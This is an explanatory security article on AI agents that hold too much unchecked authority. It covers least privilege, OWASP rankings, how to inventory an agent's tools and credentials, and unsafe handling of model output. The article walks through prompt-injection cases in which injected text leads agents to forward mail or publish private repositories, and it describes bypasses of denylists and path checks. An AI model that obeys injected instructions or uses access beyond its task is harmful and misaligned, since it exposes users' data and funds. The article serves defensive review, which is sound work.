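# Architectural shortcuts that give AI agents too much unchecked authority, and how to find them in a review

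## What gives an AI agent its power, and what counts as a dangerous shortcut

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses actions, and has other software carry them out. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Tools and a harness let it do things like send an email or delete a customer's record. Tools are functions that the model can ask the harness to run. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's prompt, runs the tool calls and returns the results. How much harm an agent can do depends partly on how well the model behaves, but the harness sets the limit, and people often decide in a hurry what goes into it.

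### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent about the weather in San Francisco, the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The harness sends the model the question along with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model cannot look up the weather. It produces a short piece of structured text, the core of which is this:

`{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "celsius"}}`

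So far nothing has happened in the outside world. The harness reads the text, finds the function of that name in its own code and runs it with those inputs. If the weather service requires a key, the function supplies it. The answer, "15 degrees", goes back into the conversation as text, and the model either replies to the user or makes another request, which the harness handles the same way. Errors also go back as text, and a failed call does not end the loop. Claude, Anthropic's model, will correct an incomplete request and retry two or three times before it apologises to the user.

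Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." If a payment function replaces the weather function, the model still supplies only a name and some inputs. The function changes, and so does the credential (a password, key or token) it uses to log in to another system. The model receives the tool's description and results, but never its code. A builder can therefore describe a tool as "read the customer's orders" and have it log in under an account that could also erase them, and nobody reading the conversation would notice.

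An agent's authority is everything it can read, change, spend or send, whether or not anyone intended it. Some tools add far more authority than others. Anthropic publishes definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files or control a desktop, and the builder's software runs these tools. With a shell, the model writes the commands itself, so the agent can do whatever the account running them can do on that machine. Other tools, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and a whole series of calls may finish before the builder's software receives anything. A policy check is ordinary code between the model and its tools that allows, refuses or holds each call by fixed rules. If the check runs in the builder's software, it usually receives those server-side calls too late to stop them.

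### Anti-patterns, bugs and bad behaviour

An architectural anti-pattern is a design that builders keep choosing because it looks convenient, and that fails in a predictable way. The anti-patterns covered here either give an agent authority its task does not need, called excess authority, or leave the authority it does need unchecked. For example, an agent that only summarises mail has excess authority if its login can also send mail.

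An anti-pattern differs from a bug, which is a mistake in one program, such as a check that compares the wrong two values, and is fixed once someone corrects the line. In an anti-pattern, every line may do exactly what its author intended, and the next team will build the same thing again for the same reasons.

Even an agent that is "working as designed" can take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve if its permissions are too broad or its boundaries unclear, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit foundation whose top-ten lists many security teams use as a baseline, calls this flaw excessive agency. The definition in its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model go wrong, whether an invented fact, an ambiguous request or an attacker.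 A better model may make such actions rarer, but it doesn't reduce what the agent can reach when one happens.

Many anti-patterns only make agents unreliable or expensive. IBM's documentation for agent builders warns against 500-line prompts, relying on the conversation history to keep track of a long job, and passing legal notices through a model that will paraphrase them. Builders should fix these problems, but none of them gives the agent extra power. IBM also lists agents that act with no constraints, which it blames for runaway costs and harmful sequences of actions. That is as much a security problem as a reliability one. To address both, IBM suggests a budget of, for example, five calls or ten dollars per session, and human confirmation before the agent deletes anything, makes a purchase or writes to outsiders.

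### Least privilege and the model that someone fools

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this least privilege. OWASP applies the rule to an agent that recommends products to shoppers. The agent may need to read the products table in a database, but it should not be able to access other tables or to insert, change or delete anything. The database should enforce these limits through the permissions of the agent's login, whatever the model produces.

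Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, reprinted the two authors' reasoning for students of computer security, and it also applies well to agents. Least privilege mainly limits the damage from accidents or errors, so it is useful even when there is no attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. According to the same pages, excess authority survives testing because normal use doesn't include attempts at unauthorized access, so nobody notices that such access is possible. A demonstration of an agent is normal use, so it will run smoothly with an administrator's login and won't reveal the excess authority.

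The rule is hard to apply. Even for conventional programs, people have trouble working out the smallest set of privileges a job will ever need, and an agent's job may not be known until a user types it in. A reviewer will often have to settle for the narrowest authority that covers a whole class of tasks.

Blast radius is the most damage that one wrong or hijacked action could do. Dave Hayes of the identity company FusionAuth told the security firm ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach one record instead of the whole database, the breach shrinks to "a log entry". That can understate the harm, since the record may be somebody's medical file, but the breach is still much smaller.

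The most discussed way to fool an agent is prompt injection, in which someone with no right to instruct the agent gets text into its input that the model follows as an instruction. For example, a stranger emails someone whose agent summarises their inbox, and the model follows a sentence in the email addressed to the agent. The email is untrusted input, meaning text the agent reads that someone other than its operator or user could have written.

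Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. Programmers brought it under control by sending commands and data separately. But language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, so each defence makes an attack less likely without ruling it out. Ordinary care has not been enough to protect them, although Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, recalled that people at first expected it to be. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's 2026 advice to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

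### Three root causes in one mailbox

OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. It distinguishes the three with one example, a personal assistant that summarises incoming mail. The developer chose a ready-made plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker's email contains hidden instructions that make the agent search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

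The excess functionality is the plugin's send function, which a summariser doesn't need. If the plugin could only read mail, the model would have had no send function to call. The excess permissions are in the credential, whose scope (the list of operations and resources it allows) includes sending. With a read-only scope, the mail provider would have refused the message even if the send function existed. The excess autonomy is the lack of an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person or another program to agree before it acts. If the user had needed to press "send" on each draft, they might have noticed the message.

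Any of these three repairs could have stopped this theft, but they leave different risks. Removing the send function leaves the credential as powerful as before, so another tool that can get hold of it, such as a shell, can still send mail. Narrowing the credential's scope works whatever tools the agent has, because the mail provider refuses the request. An approval step leaves all the authority in place and relies on somebody reading the drafts. None of the three prevents the injection, so the model could still write the user a false summary. OWASP treats logging and limits on the sending rate as weaker still, since they reduce the damage without preventing it.

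Permissions can also cover too many people's data. In OWASP's example, a tool meant to read the current user's documents logs in with a privileged account that can open every user's documents. The task needs each of the tool's operations, so a reviewer who checks only for unneeded functions will approve the tool.

### How OWASP ranks the problem, and what a rank is worth

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Improper output handling, in which a program passes the model's text to a shell, database or web page without adequate checks, fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop on the list.

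Previous editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, according to ReversingLabs, the project also gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Those incidents count for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' votes for the rest, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners. At that weight, the incident data can do little except shift an entry where it differs widely from the votes.

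The list therefore mostly reflects expert concern, checked against recorded incidents. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. An Invicti article repeats the claim but also names the disclosure of sensitive information as the only entry where votes and incidents fully agree, so it is unclear how closely they agree on excessive agency.

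Incident counts don't show how often agents run into trouble, because nobody knows how many ran over the same period without any, and public databases miss the attacks that companies stop or keep quiet about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first, would miss the top ten on raw incidents alone, and that OWASP attributes this to successful defence. Ranks are also relative. OWASP widened its entry on output handling this year, yet the entry fell to tenth. Advait Patel, a security engineer who runs another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent. Its tenth place is therefore not a reason to skip it in a review. It also helps to know that Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, as Constantin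 (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems*.

This ranking covers models used as components inside applications. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that act with their own tools and memory. It drew on input from more than a hundred contributors, and its entries include tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and unexpected code execution.

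Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, disputes this diagnosis. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes it less capable and less secure. He added that an agent's behaviour varies slightly on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. His first argument does not really conflict with least privilege, which lets an agent that repairs code write to that code. He is right about behaviour, but that is a good reason to review permissions instead, because a credential's scope stays the same between runs unless somebody changes it. His concern that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps is harder to dismiss.

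### Why builders take the shortcuts

Most of these shortcuts are sensible at the time. A demonstration has a deadline, one user and perhaps some invented data, and an administrator's login is the quickest way to make it work. If people like the demonstration, it becomes the product, with the login still in it. OWASP describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a developer tries a plugin, replaces it with a better one, and leaves the old one where the agent can still call it. Ready-made plugins can also give an agent unneeded access, because a developer who only wants to read documents may get a plugin that can also modify and delete them.

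General tools also have a technical advantage. Anthropic trained Claude on its own definitions for the shell and other standard tools, and reports that Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. OWASP recommends using a tool that can only write files instead of a shell that can also run other commands. A builder who follows that advice has more code to maintain and may lose some reliability, but the trade is usually worth making.

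Every approval step also interrupts someone, and IBM warns that too little autonomy produces a slow chatbot that people find tiresome. Builders notice right away when a permission is too narrow, because it causes an error message, but they may not notice that one is too broad until something goes wrong, perhaps a year later. As a result, nearly every correction a builder makes under pressure widens the agent's authority.

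Permission screens make this worse. According to the summary in Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, one of the 1975 principles is that people will not set protections correctly if the way to specify them makes no sense to them. If a screen shows a long list of scopes named after a provider's internal services next to a single box for full access, a developer may well choose full access.

### The order of a review

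A review starts with an inventory, because nobody can narrow the permissions of an agent they don't know about. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the security company Mend.io suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools or other systems, whether it keeps anything between sessions, what it can write to, and what is downstream of that. Mend.io sells tools for finding such components, but the questions are useful without them.

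After the inventory, the reviewer follows the model's output to every place where it takes effect and looks for code that executes it unchecked. The reviewer then checks which credentials the model could read, how much each credential allows, and whose authority the agent uses when it acts for a particular user or through another agent. Those facts expose dangerous combinations, such as an agent that reads strangers' email, holds private files and can send messages out. The safeguards are tested after this because the reviewer needs to know what they are supposed to stop. The reviewer looks for rules that exist only in the prompt, tries the approval steps, and checks what the company could undo and which systems it keeps apart. The last step is to rank the findings and decide what may ship.

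## Listing everything the agent can reach

A review starts with a list of everything the agent can reach: its tools, its credentials, the data those credentials give access to, the machine it runs on, the networks that machine can contact, and any other agents it can instruct. Much of this work is clerical, but it leads to some of the easiest fixes, because deleting a tool the agent never needed takes a few minutes and rarely breaks anything.

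The first step is to find the agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes "shadow agents", assistants and scripts that can call tools although nobody in the organisation registered them. They may run on a shared key or on access that one employee granted, so the systems they use record only a generic login. The paper proposes recording which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which other agents it can create, and who is responsible for it. It also warns that heavy paperwork drives people to build agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than hiding it.

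Each agent needs one inventory of all the systems it uses. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk to the team that approved it, but nobody approved the combination.

### Declared and actual authority

Declared authority is what the agent may do according to the design document or a tool's description. Actual authority is what a process running as the agent could do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this "effective authority" and defines it as the set of operation and resource pairs, such as "write" and "repository A", that the agent can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

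Their example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. This protocol is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logged in with one of GitHub's older, broad tokens, about 40 tools will work in any repository open to that user, and 16 of them can make changes. A design document that reads "summarises issues" would describe the task accurately but leave out almost everything a reviewer needs to know about the assistant's authority.

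The gap also grows over time. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, grants broader access than necessary, and never revisits the grant. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that new features bring new scopes, but nobody removes the scopes when a feature is dropped. An agent's access can also grow without any action by its builder. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all applications that connect to MCP servers switch on new tools automatically, so if a remote server adds a tool for deleting repositories, any connected agent that uses one of these applications can call it from then on. An inventory therefore needs a date, and Surapani and colleagues recommend a fresh approval whenever a tool appears or its description changes.

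Reviewers can't rely on what add-ons declare either. An agent skill is a bundle of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that the permission field in a skill restricts nothing, so a skill can reach far more than it lists. Browsers, by contrast, enforce the permissions that extensions declare. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (2026) compared 4,556 skills with their descriptions and confirmed that 413 did something security-relevant that they had not disclosed. In 357 of those, the undisclosed behaviour moved credentials, user input or local files towards an outside destination or into code that ran on the machine. The descriptions of another 1,106 skills were only vague, usually about caches and settings. A reviewer who makes the same comparison should expect many harmless mismatches and look mainly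 for undisclosed behaviour that sends data out or runs code.

To find out what an agent can reach, a reviewer can start with the configuration. The tool list that the harness sends to the model in a live session is more reliable than the one in the design document, which may be months old. The configuration also shows which account the process runs under, which folders it can open and which network rules apply to it.

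The next source is the issuer of each credential. A provider's settings page or a database's list of grants shows what a login allows, including roles inherited from a group, which are easy to miss.

The reviewer then runs a live test, using a plain script under the agent's account to try things that ought to fail, preferably in a test copy with the same permissions. The script might try to read the record of a customer who has no open ticket, change a dummy record created for the test, or contact an outside address that the reviewer controls. The script should not involve the model, because a model might decline an action that its permissions allow, and it might not decline the next time.

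Checking scopes misses a second credential on the disk, and probing finds only what somebody thought to try. Parkinson and colleagues consider complete coverage the most demanding assumption in their design, because tools may contain their own credentials and tool servers may keep old tokens. If the reviewer can't establish what something allows, they should list it as "unknown" in the inventory and treat it as reachable.

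### An invented example: a shop's support agent

In this invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles 200 support tickets a day. According to the design document, the agent "answers questions about orders and issues small refunds". It has 12 tools but called only 5 of them in the last 90 days. All 12 log in through one service account, a login for a program instead of a person. The account can read all 40,000 customer records and refund any amount. To handle a ticket, the agent needs only one customer's record and the ability to refund up to $100.

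| What the agent can reach | What it allows in fact | Used in 90 days | What a ticket needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Reading any ticket | Yes | This ticket |
| `search_help` | Searching the public help pages | Yes | The same |
| `run_sql` | Reading all 40,000 customer records with any query | Yes | One record |
| `send_email` | Writing to any address | Yes | A reply to this customer |
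| `issue_refund` | Refunding any amount on any order | Yes | At most $100 on this order |
| `get_order` | Reading one order and its customer's record | No | The same |
| `report_unsafe_product` | Alerting the shop's safety team | No | The same, perhaps once a year |
| `issue_refund_old` | Refunding any amount, through older code | No | Nothing |
| `export_customers` | Copying all customer records to a file | No | Nothing |
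| `fetch_url` | Sending a request to any web address | No | Nothing |
| `run_shell` | Running any command on the agent's server | No | Nothing |
| `ask_warehouse_agent` | Sending any instruction to the warehouse's agent | No | Nothing |
| Service account | Reading every customer record and refunding any amount | Yes | One record, at most $100 |
| Server | Opening every file the agent's process can read | Yes | The agent's own program files |
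| Network | Contacting any outside address | Yes | The model, mail and payment services |

The last column takes the most work, because no log or settings page contains it. Somebody who knows the job has to fill it in, ideally using a sample of real tickets. The difference between that column and the second is the agent's excess authority.

### Five levels at which to narrow it

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels. The first is the tool inventory, the set of tools the model can see. The shop should remove `export_customers` from this inventory.

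At the level of invocation, a reviewer checks whether the current step needs each tool the agent legitimately has. The shop's agent doesn't need `issue_refund` to answer a question about delivery times, so the harness could offer that tool only after a customer asks for a refund.

Arguments are the inputs to a call, such as the recipient, the file path or the amount. Here the shop would cap refunds at $100 and accept only the order the ticket is about. The shop has to enforce the cap in the refund function or the payment service, where the model can't change it.

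The data level concerns how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. To tell a customer where a parcel is, the agent needs the order's status but probably not the customer's date of birth. A Microsoft developer blog post from May 2026 shows one way to enforce such a limit. The agent's token contains a customer number and a region, and the MCP server uses them to filter every answer. If the token specifies customer 178 and the USA, the agent sees only that customer's stocks in that region, whatever it asks for. The server's code needs no special authorization logic, but the token has to be well designed.

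The delegation level covers other agents. If the support agent hands a subtask to another agent, the second agent should receive only the authority the subtask requires. For example, an agent that only has to summarise a complaint should not inherit the power to issue refunds.

A review needs to go beyond the tool list, which is the easiest part to read. Surapani and colleagues warn that hiding tools leaves every remaining tool as powerful as before. If the shop removed all seven unused tools, its agent could still refund any amount and read every customer's record.

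Narrowing an agent's access can also block calls that the task needs. *Ajar* (2026) measures both effects on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that includes prompt injections. It scores the share of unneeded calls that a defence lets through, with more weight on harmful ones, and the share of needed calls that it lets through. Two of five defences had scores for unneeded calls less than 0.009 apart, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more ordinary tasks with one than with the other. So when a team reports how much its defence blocks, the reviewer should also ask how many legitimate requests now fail.

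### General-purpose and leftover tools

The first anti-pattern in the catalogue is giving an agent a tool that accepts any database query, web request or shell command when a narrow tool would do. Builders have good reasons to do this, since one `run_sql` function saves them writing and testing perhaps twenty lookup functions and lets the agent answer questions that nobody foresaw.

A general tool is limited only by its credential, and its calls are hard to check against a policy. When the agent calls `get_order`, a policy check can compare the order number with the one on the ticket. For `run_sql`, the check would have to work out what an arbitrary query will return, which is much harder to do reliably. OWASP and Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* both advise builders to prefer single-purpose tools.

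A leftover tool such as `issue_refund_old` may lack limits that the team later added to its replacement, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can use either version. *MCP-38* describes such an attacker as gaining the union of all the tools' capabilities. Ready-made servers can add many more tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted more than 90 in GitHub's official server in November 2025, when most applications gave users no easy way to restrict an agent to a safe subset. This count is more than twice the one in the October 2026 example above, so a tool count should name the version and settings it came from.

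Parkinson and colleagues cite a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user had asked only about public material, but the agent's token gave it access to all of the user's repositories. A token limited to read access on the one public repository would have prevented the attack.

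A reviewer can find general-purpose tools by checking the input definitions for free-text fields with names like `query`, `command`, `url`, `code` or `path`. For each field, the reviewer asks what the most harmful input it accepts would do under the tool's login. To find leftover tools, the reviewer can look for pairs that do the same job and for tools that no current instruction or test mentions.

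Fixing `run_sql` starts with the shop's logs, which contain every query the agent ran over some 18,000 tickets. Most of these queries will probably fall into a few groups, each of which can become a narrow function. The team will then have to maintain those functions, and a human colleague will handle the occasional odd request. The change also saves tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge, because tool descriptions take up room in the model's input. GitHub's 90 tools used more than 46,000 tokens.

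Some agents need general tools. A coding agent is not much use without a shell, and an analyst's agent has to write its own queries. For these agents, the limits have to come from outside the tool, for example from a read-only login to a database view that omits sensitive columns, or from an isolated machine.

A harder objection is that the right limits change from task to task. The GitHub assistant that needed to read one repository may next have to repair a failing build, which requires write access. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small amount of permanent authority and granting more temporarily, within bounds the owner sets in advance. GitHub can already issue tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire after an hour. The wider proposal is untested, since its worked example is a simulation with illustrative settings.

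### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

Cloud providers and security companies offer software that finds excess permissions automatically. It lists the permissions a login holds, checks the logs for some period, often 90 days, and recommends removing whatever the login didn't use. GitHub (2023) released such a tool for its workflows, the automatic jobs that test or publish code. It monitors them as they run and recommends the minimum permissions. The method takes little work, and nobody has to judge what the job requires.

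That is also its weakness, because the software treats the tools an agent has used as the tools it needs. In the shop, it would recommend keeping the 5 tools that the agent called and removing the other 7. According to the last column of the inventory, 3 of those 12 recommendations would be wrong.

It would remove `report_unsafe_product`, because no customer reported a dangerous product in those 90 days. Permissions that are necessary but rarely needed look unused, and the shop would discover the mistake during an emergency. A longer log helps with yearly events such as stocktaking or tax returns, but not with accidents. To account for accidents, somebody has to ask the owner before removing anything. If the permission is powerful, the shop can grant it temporarily when needed. `report_unsafe_product` sends an alert to the safety team, so it is harmless enough to keep.

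Going by the log, the shop would also keep `run_sql` and remove `get_order`, the safer tool, although `get_order` could have answered the same questions. The agent picked the more general tool, as 6 of 11 models did in over 30% of cases in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), so a permission in constant use may still be unnecessary.

The same problem affects the customer records. Each ticket needs only one record, or 0.0025% of the table, but the logs could make permission to read the whole table look well justified. The agent handles 18,000 tickets in 90 days, and if each came from a different customer, the logs would show legitimate use of 45% of the 40,000 records. The comparison would also miss the lack of an upper limit on refunds, because it shows only that the agent used its refund permission.

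Usage logs are still useful for deciding which permissions to question. Parkinson and colleagues suggest proposing unused permissions for removal and letting the owner decide. They treat repeated use as evidence that a permission is needed, but not that holding it permanently is safe. After reviewing the table this way, the shop would keep six tools: `read_ticket`, `search_help`, `get_order`, `report_unsafe_product`, and narrower versions of `send_email` and `issue_refund`.

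### How much excess authority there is

Parkinson and colleagues support their case with findings that cloud identities use 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of GitHub workflows have too many. Both figures are real, but they predate most of today's agents and don't measure agents.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments across the three largest cloud platforms. An identity here is any login, whether a person's or a program's. Logins used by programs exercised less than 5% of their permissions, and over 80% of those logins had exercised none in 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the share of permissions used at 2%, across 209 million identities.

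The figure is low partly because the platforms offered over 40,000 different permissions in 2023, and more than half of the identities held all of them. An administrator with every permission would have to use 400 of them to reach 1%. The figure shows that companies grant administrator rights far too freely, but not that a careful review could remove 99% of an ordinary login's permissions. Microsoft, which measured this gap, also sold a product for closing it.

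The 99.8% comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, found through activity records from 2019 to July 2021. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow permission to write to its repository unless the developer chose otherwise, and only 900 workflows set their permissions at all. The figure is therefore essentially the share of workflows left on the default. It probably overstates how many had more permission than they needed, because the researchers found the repositories by looking for automated changes to them, and some of those workflows must have needed to write.

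In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for workflows in new organisations and in new repositories in personal accounts, but left existing ones unchanged. That June, it reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. A reviewer should therefore check an account's creation date as well as the provider's current default.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP servers, which provide tools to agents, for functions that touch sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%) and system functions, such as starting other programs, in 1,237 (48%). File functions appeared in 613 and direct memory access in 25. This access isn't necessarily excessive, since a web search tool has to use the network. It is worrying because MCP servers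 typically run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation, so a server that can start programs can usually start any program the user can.

*SkillScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess because it compares what a skill does with what the user asked for. In 7,033 of 16,743 test tasks (42%), the skill did something the task did not require. The skills' written instructions caused more of this than their code did, so a reviewer who scans only the code will miss much of it. Because the test counts only what skills did, an agent with an administrator's login would still pass if it did only what each task required.

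Figures for companies' own agents are scarcer. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services could at any moment take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable sells cloud security products, and the figure covers only one provider.

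## Tracing model output that is executed without a check

Once the inventory shows which tools the agent has, the reviewer can read their code. The anti-pattern is model output that goes straight into a sink, a place in the program where text takes effect. Python's `eval` and `exec` run text as code, a shell runs it as a command, and a database runs it as a query. A browser displays it as a page and runs any script it contains. File paths and web addresses are sinks too, because they determine what the program opens. So are page templates, and so are deserialisers, which rebuild a program's objects from stored text and in some formats run code in the process.

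Developers take this shortcut because it needs very little code and gives good results. A model that is unreliable at arithmetic can often write a line of Python that computes the answer correctly, and running that line takes one call to `exec`.

### One unsafe function and its repair

Suppose the shop's `get_order` tool looks like this:

```python
def get_order(order_id):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id}")
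```

The function pastes whatever the model supplied into the query. If the value is `5821`, the shop gets one order back. But the database treats the whole string as a command, so a longer value can change what the query does and perhaps return every order in the table. A repaired version is only slightly longer:

```python
def get_order(order_id, ticket):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders"
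        " WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (int(order_id), ticket.customer_id))
```

`int` raises an error unless it can turn the value into a whole number. The question marks make this a parameterised query, in which the database receives the values separately from the SQL and never runs them as commands. The customer number comes from the ticket, which the harness supplies and the model cannot edit, so a query for another customer's order returns nothing.

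The shop needs the repair even if only its own staff use the agent, because the agent also reads untrusted input, such as customers' emails, and the model may repeat it. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, rebuilt prompts from public Python programs and compared 8,119 values inserted into those prompts with the model's outputs. In 33% of cases the model copied whole phrases from the value, and in only 7% the value left no trace in the output. An order number that the model invents reaches the database by the same route. The program should therefore treat model output like text that a stranger typed into a web form.

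### What each layer of validation misses

Many builders start with a schema, a fixed list of fields and types that the output must match. A schema catches a missing field or a paragraph where a number should be, but it usually accepts anything in a text field. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 flaw in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. Its schema required the page address to be text, and its code checked only that the address wasn't empty. An attacker could therefore get the agent to fetch internal pages that outsiders could not open. A contributor restricted the tool to public addresses, but a user pointed out that the new check was minimal and had inherited known bypasses from another project.

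The flaw can also be in the code that parses the model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 example in vLLM, a program for running models. The vulnerability was in the code that extracts tool calls from the model's text.

Narrow types are much stronger. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined popular agents and inspected 83 sinks that their scanner had not reported as vulnerable. Validation code protected four of them, and it worked because it was strict, for example accepting only integers. Types give less protection when a field has to contain free text, such as a reply to a customer.

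Parameterised queries protect only values. Databases generally don't accept a table name or a sort order as a parameter, so the program should choose those from a fixed list. Parameters can't protect the shop's `run_sql`, because the model writes the entire query.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) examines AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow program ComfyUI that runs Python written by a model. AnyNode used a denylist, rejecting code that contained any of a short list of dangerous names. Python has other ways to open a file, and the researchers used one to write to the host machine. An incomplete denylist leaves a hole that nobody notices, whereas an incomplete allowlist, which names what the program accepts, usually causes an error message that someone will report.

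Allowlists can still be bypassed. The coding tool gpt-engineer tried to keep its edits inside one folder by making every path begin with that folder's name, but it did this before resolving the path. A path could therefore begin in the right folder and lead out of it, and the researchers used this to create a file in the administrator's home folder. The program should resolve the path first and then check where it leads.

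The last layer checks meaning. Suppose a customer reports that a $12 mug arrived cracked, and the model calls `issue_refund` with the correct order number and an amount of $95. The output fits the schema, and the amount is under the shop's $100 cap. To catch the error, the refund function has to look up what the customer paid and subtract any earlier refunds. Android Developers recommends that the systems behind a tool make such checks themselves on every request. Even then, the model might refund the full $12 when the shop's policy allows only half, and the function will miss that unless it also checks the policy.

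Some builders rely on the model to clean up its own output. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found that models do this inconsistently. A stronger model blocked more of the obvious attacks but still passed on values that looked like ordinary arguments, such as web addresses and dates. The paper recommends checking input where the skill receives it.

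Shi and colleagues favour having the model do the checking. They added security warnings to the tools' descriptions and had the model reconsider each call. On a test set of 792 malicious prompts, only 0.13% of attacks then succeeded. The method could help with a server that somebody else maintains, but a check in code is more dependable because it treats the same value the same way every time and a reviewer can read exactly what it allows.

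### From LangChain to MCP servers

The early cases centred on LangChain, a popular framework for building applications around models. One of its components answered maths questions by having the model write code and then running it. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports that this was published as a vulnerability in 2023, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Of the 35 known flaws listed by He and colleagues, nine are code-injection flaws in LangChain with identifiers from 2023.

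Other frameworks had flaws like LangChain's. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks. All but one allowed remote code execution (RCE), meaning that an outsider could run code on the server. Developers confirmed 17 of the 20. The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected and successfully attacked 17.

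The same flaw still appears in newer software. In 2025, a document question-answering agent in the Langroid framework evaluated an expression the model had written, which could give an attacker control of the host. Xu and colleagues describe a 2026 flaw in OpenClaw, a widely used personal assistant, that let a command past an allowlist and could expose the machine's password file. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 published vulnerabilities in MCP software as of February 2026, most of them critical or high in severity. Most involved command injection, access to files outside the permitted folder or remote code execution. Shi and colleagues searched more broadly, including problem reports on GitHub, and counted 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation.

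Most flaws in AI software, however, don't involve the model. Ma and colleagues reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found only 41 that an attacker needed the model to exploit. They left out unclear cases, so the true number may be higher. Twenty of the 41 involved running code or expressions the model had generated, and 7 involved running database queries it had generated. Another 7 came from its choice of tools or arguments, 4 from displaying its output, and 3 from parsing it. A reviewer who looks only for these flaws will miss the ordinary ones, such as a login page that accepts anyone.

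An unchecked sink also often comes with other weaknesses. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), 37% of the security advisories involved all three of the following: prompt manipulation, weak output handling and the authority to execute something.

### How taint analysis follows the text

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data can reach a sink. The analyst marks the sources, the places where untrusted data enters the program, and the tool follows each marked value through the code. If the program copies the value into another variable, joins it to a longer string or passes it to another function, the mark goes with it. The mark disappears if the program replaces the value with a constant or puts it through an adequate check. If a marked value reaches a sink, the tool reports the path it took.

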